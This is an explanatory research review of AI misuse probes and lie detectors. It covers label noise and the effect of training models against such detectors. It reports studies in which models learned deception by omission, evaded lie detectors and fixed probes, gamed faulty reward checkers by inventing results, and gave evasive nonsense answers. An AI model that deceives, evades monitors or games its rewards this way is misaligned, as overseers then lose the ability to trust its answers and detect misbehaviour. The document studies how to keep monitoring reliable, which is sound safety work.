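Here pₜ = σ(z̄ₜ/2) gives more weight to suspicious windows, and μ is the weighted average of the window scores. The penalty discourages isolated spikes in harmless text. It doesn't apply to harmful exchanges, because the harmful passages may be far apart. When He and colleagues applied the penalty to all exchanges, most results got slightly worse. Once deployed, the probe uses a running average of the window scores, with 10% of the weight on the newest score.

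The table shows the log-space AUROC, in percent, which measures detection at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

| Training method | Biology, Llama-3.1-8B | Biology, Qwen3-8B | Chemistry, Llama-3.1-8B | Chemistry, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' loss | 65.4 | 60.9 | 78.9 | 73.5 |
| The same, with the penalty | 69.0 | 63.2 | 79.3 | 74.4 |
| Eight highest windows | 78.8 | 77.7 | 81.0 | 75.5 |
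| Eight highest windows, with the penalty | 82.2 | 80.5 | 81.7 | 76.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the eight highest windows, and the improvement is much larger for biology than for chemistry. Llama's chemistry results varied by one to three points between training runs, so its gain on chemistry is uncertain. On biology, Llama's ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.4% to 98.2% because most of the benefit is at low false positive rates.

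The eight windows may not provide separate evidence, because neighbouring windows overlap. Each token appears in up to 16 windows, so one extreme token can still raise all eight scores. He et al. also tried four and 16 windows, and eight worked best.

For chemistry, the choice of activations mattered more than the new loss. Most probes read the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. Reading the output of each layer's MLP block instead raised the score by 7 to 12 points, depending on the model.

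Simpler probes often did better than this method on high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons data. All the probes did worse on harmless prompts that contained alarming biological terms, and most flagged requests for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease.

Grouping tokens also doesn't correct a wrong label on the whole exchange. If a judge labels a harmful exchange harmless, training lowers the scores of its eight highest-scoring windows, which are probably the harmful ones.

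### 10,000 judge labels or 500 gold labels?

Suppose the team with 10,000 judge labels is monitoring a 7B model. For the same price, it can buy 10,000 more judge labels or have people carefully relabel 500 of its existing requests. The table compares these options for random flips and patterned errors. The figures for random flips combine Wu and Wei's scaling law for truth probes with the multiplier for lost labels, as before. The figures for patterned errors are the share of requests that a sufficiently flexible probe with unlimited data would get wrong.

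| Purchase | 20% random flips: predicted probe error (1 − AUROC) | 70% of harmful fiction labelled benign: requests misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 8% |
| 10,000 more judge labels | 0.16 | 8% |
| 500 gold labels on random requests | 0.20 | 8% |
| 500 gold labels on fiction, discarding the judge's other fiction labels | 0.21 | 0% |

When label errors are random, judge labels are a better purchase for training than gold labels. Relabelling 500 requests helps only about as much as buying 890 more judge labels. Gold labels would still be useful for choosing the threshold and the penalty strength.

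When the judge's errors are patterned, 10,000 more of its labels would repeat the same mistake. Relabelling 500 random requests would correct about 28 harmful stories, leaving 532 of the 800 labelled benign. Relabelling 500 stories instead would correct about 175, giving 415 of the 800 the right label, but that majority is too narrow for a real probe to learn from reliably. Discarding the judge's labels on the other 1,100 stories works better, with each of the 500 gold labels counted 3.2 times to keep fiction's share of the training data the same. With only 500 labels, a real probe would still make some mistakes on fiction.

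A team that doesn't know which kind of error it has can start by relabelling 200 random requests. If the errors are random flips, it would find about 40 mistakes spread across all kinds of content, and could spend the rest of its budget on 6,000 judge labels. If the errors follow the fiction pattern, it would find only about 11 mistakes, all of them harmful stories labelled benign, and should spend its remaining 300 gold labels on fiction.

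## What happens when a noisy detector is used to train the model?

A detector's mistakes matter more when developers reward the model for good scores, because training makes highly scored behaviour more common. If a detector misses one rare kind of deception, a few deceptive answers get through during monitoring, but training the model on that detector's scores may make that kind of answer the usual one.

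Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are honest, 18% contain outright lies and 2% mislead by omission. The detector flags every lie but no omissions, so it catches 90% of deceptive answers. An honest answer earns a reward of 1, a flagged answer −1, and an unflagged deceptive answer 2, because raters who don't notice the deception prefer it to the truth. The developers also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If the penalty is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and has weight τ, training that fully optimises this objective gives

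new share ∝ old share · e^(reward/τ)

A second detector also misses 10% of deceptive answers, but at random. Lies and omissions then both earn 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7 on average, less than honesty earns.

| Penalty weight τ | Deceptive answers after training, random misses | Deceptive answers after training, omissions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 0.03% | 58% |
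| 0.1 | Almost none | 99.8% |

Both detectors start with the same error rate on the same model. As the penalty weakens, training with the first nearly eliminates deception, while training with the second makes it almost universal.

Training can also make the detector worse at monitoring even when it makes the model more honest. With τ = 1 and the detector that misses omissions, deception falls from 20% to 9%, but most of the remaining deception is by omission. The detector now catches only 31% of deceptive answers, so any bound on its error calculated before training no longer applies.

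### How much noise can a reward contain?

Developers often train models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains that if a checker makes random errors, accepting a share α of bad answers and rejecting a share β of good ones, the average reward gap between good and bad answers shrinks to 1 − α − β times its error-free size. Random label errors weaken a probe's training signal by the same factor.

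Models can tolerate a lot of this noise. In one experiment in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of maths questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed with only 30% flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and patterned errors by training two small models to do long decimal sums. Random errors mostly slowed learning. A checker that rejected correct answers in a common format also mostly slowed learning, because the models learned to use another format.

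Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with one that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and 0.6% with one that accepted any answer containing "python". Answers that began with "Certainly" usually contained sound arithmetic, so rewarding them did limited harm. Answers that mentioned Python tended to include code that the model couldn't run, followed by an invented result.

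Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the advantage that answers with the rewarded feature would have had under a correct checker. Common features with a positive average tended to stop progress early, while common features with a negative average made performance collapse. Rare features with a negative average usually died out. The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one did less harm than one that accepted errors on only one side, even though the one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start.

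When a deception detector misses a lie, it approves an answer it should reject, as a checker does when it accepts a wrong sum. These misses behave like random errors only if the model can't learn during training what the missed answers have in common.

Rewards from a correct checker at every tenth training step mostly prevented the early plateaus, but preventing a collapse required them at every second step.

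### Lie detectors in preference training

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested a setting much like the opening example. They built a dataset of about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one prompt, a company's log records that its app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, to which the deceptive answer is no.

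The detector was a logistic regression probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, trained on correct labels for 5% of the data. Simulated raters compared the answers in the remaining pairs, using the same three rewards as the example. They preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, but usually rejected a lie the detector flagged. Cundy and Gleave trained Llama on these preferences with either GRPO or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the fixed pairs of answers instead of generating new ones.

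| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Deceptive answers from the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

GPT-4o classified the trained models' answers and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so its mistakes could account for much of the 8% but not the 93%.

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly as the detector's true positive rate (TPR) fell, and more than 85% of answers were deceptive once the TPR was below about 75%. If the detector's misses had been random, the average reward for a lie would have been 2 − 3 × TPR, which exceeds the reward for honesty only when the TPR is below one third. The actual threshold was much higher, which suggests that the misses followed a pattern that training could exploit. With DPO, deception increased gradually as the TPR fell and stayed below 25% at realistic TPRs.

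A threshold that suits a deployed monitor may be too strict for training. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector caught about 68% of lies, and GRPO produced mostly deceptive models when the KL penalty was weak, though a stronger penalty brought deception close to zero. Raising the false positive rate to 1% let the detector catch about 91% of lies, and the strength of the penalty then mattered much less.

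Cundy and Gleave think the more sensitive detector left too few undetected lies for the reward model, which learns to predict the raters' preferences, to recognise them. They expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, so a true positive rate of 90% may not be enough for them. A more powerful reward model already led to more deception at the same true positive rate.

Their detector always read the original Llama's activations, even when it scored a trained model's answers. Training could therefore change the text but not how the original Llama represented it. Many of the deceptive GRPO model's answers still scored higher than truthful ones, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

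### Training on the activations themselves

Developers can also put the probe's score directly into the training loss, which changes the same activations that the probe reads. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this with no other signal for harmlessness or honesty. At each step, the model writes answers and the probe scores every token. The probe loss is the average over tokens of

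max(0, 1 + s)

where s is the score, and a positive score indicates harmful or dishonest text. The loss reaches zero only when every token scores −1 or less. A KL penalty on ordinary conversations limits other changes to the model.

For harmfulness, the researchers used Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. They fitted the probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails. Some runs kept the initial probe throughout, while others updated it after each change to the model.

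With a fixed probe, the loss fell to zero, but the models' average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training against a detector can therefore lower its loss without removing the behaviour it is meant to catch. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially, while scores on general knowledge, maths and instruction-following stayed close to their original levels.

However, the models didn't learn to refuse, and explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses from the selected models. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many responses were broken text, especially from Mistral, so part of the improvement came from useless answers. The probe loss penalises harmful representations but doesn't specify what a good answer would be.

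The honesty results were cleaner. The team trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty and tested it on 100 prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several, and its answers remained coherent. The team used these same MASK results to choose which stage of training to report, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

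#### Could new probes still detect the property?

After training models with updated probes, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the models' activations. For harmfulness, the new probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. For honesty, they had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. New probes also worked on the models trained against a fixed harmfulness probe, so training had made the old probe unreliable without removing the information about harmfulness from the activations.

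These tests used held-out text from the datasets used to train the probes, not the trained models' own answers. The 250 examples in each class were too few to measure detection at a false positive rate of 0.1%. On MASK, a dishonesty probe had an AUROC of only 0.73 on the original Qwen and 0.69 to 0.72 after training. Training lasted only 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty.

The study didn't vary the amount of label noise, but its labels were probably imperfect. The CourtGuard audit disputed many BeaverTails labels, and the probes used each answer's label for all of its tokens. Every update reused the same labelled examples. Updating keeps a probe accurate as the activations change, but it can't correct mistakes in the labels. If the annotators had labelled all harmful fiction harmless, each updated probe would relearn that error, and training would do little to make the model's fiction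 less harmful.

### When concept labels shape the model

A concept bottleneck model uses labels even more directly. It first predicts a list of named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's back, and then identifies the species from those predictions alone. People can read the concepts to see why the model chose a species, and can correct a wrong concept to change the answer.

Park, Mun and colleagues (*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025) trained concept bottleneck models on photographs of 200 bird species, labelled for 112 concepts. They flipped each concept label at random with a fixed probability and changed species labels at the same rate.

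| Labels changed | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept alignment | Species accuracy after people correct every concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 84.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 91.6% | 71.8% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 58.4% | 53.1% |

The study's main measure of interpretability is concept alignment, or how well the model's internal representations match the true concepts. Errors in the concept labels alone caused nearly all the loss in species accuracy.

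Random label errors did far more harm here than one would expect from the accuracy of individual concepts. At 40% noise, the average number of wrong concepts per photograph rose from about 4 to 16. These mistakes were concentrated in about 23% of the concepts, where accuracy fell to 39.6%, while it stayed at 98.6% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all among that 23%.

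Correcting the concepts by hand couldn't fully restore the model's accuracy, because the layer that turns concepts into species had also learned from noisy data. At 40% noise, a model with every concept corrected was less accurate than a cleanly trained model with no corrections. Models trained on noisy data were also more sensitive to mistakes in the corrections.

Remedies helped only partly. Park and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that can change slightly without changing the loss much. It raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% at 20% noise, but only from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. They also recommend that people first correct the concepts the model is least certain about. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a preference-based loss generally preserved concept predictions better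 than the usual loss, and made human corrections more effective under noise. Both studies flipped labels at random, so their results don't show what patterned errors would do.

### Should developers train on their detectors?

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should train only on a model's output and never on the tools they use to inspect how it produced that output, because optimising against such a tool teaches the model to defeat it. Developers then lose their means of noticing misbehaviour. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, makes the milder recommendation that, all else equal, developers avoid training a model's written reasoning to "look nice".

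Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Mowshowitz about ordinary language models but describes two possible exceptions. One is a detector so thorough that no harmful thought could evade it, which Byrnes considers unlikely to work. The other is a system that stores beliefs and desires separately, so that the detector reads the beliefs while the reward based on its output directly changes only the desires. Even then, if the system happened to try a kind of deception that the detector misses, the reward could reinforce it.

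However, Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026) points out that all training optimises some imperfect proxy for good behaviour. Nanda thinks experiments should settle whether a proxy based on activations is worse than one based on output. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) also tentatively argues for being more open to such proxies, while accepting that they partly reward hidden misbehaviour.

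Cundy and Gleave give four conditions under which using a lie detector to label training data is safest:

- The detector catches more than 90% of lies in the relevant data.
- The training method learns from fixed examples instead of exploring new answers.
- A strong penalty keeps the model close to a trusted, honest one.
- Developers keep a separate monitor out of training, to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

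In the opening example, the detector catches 90% of deceptive answers, but training with a weak penalty still makes nearly every answer deceptive, so the first condition isn't sufficient. The average detection rate has to be high for each kind of deception, including kinds that are rare before training.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep updating the detector. Nanda worries that repeatedly retraining a probe would eventually produce representations that no simple probe can read, whereas a fixed probe could probably be replaced with a new one after training. But in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training improved behaviour much only when the probes were updated, and new probes still worked afterwards. Some later layers did become harder to read when a completely new probe was fitted after every step. The experiment's fifty steps are too few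 to show what would happen in a long training run.

Keeping a monitor out of training helps only if its errors differ from those of the detector used in training, so the monitor needs labels from another source. Developers also need to test the monitor on carefully labelled answers from the newly trained model.
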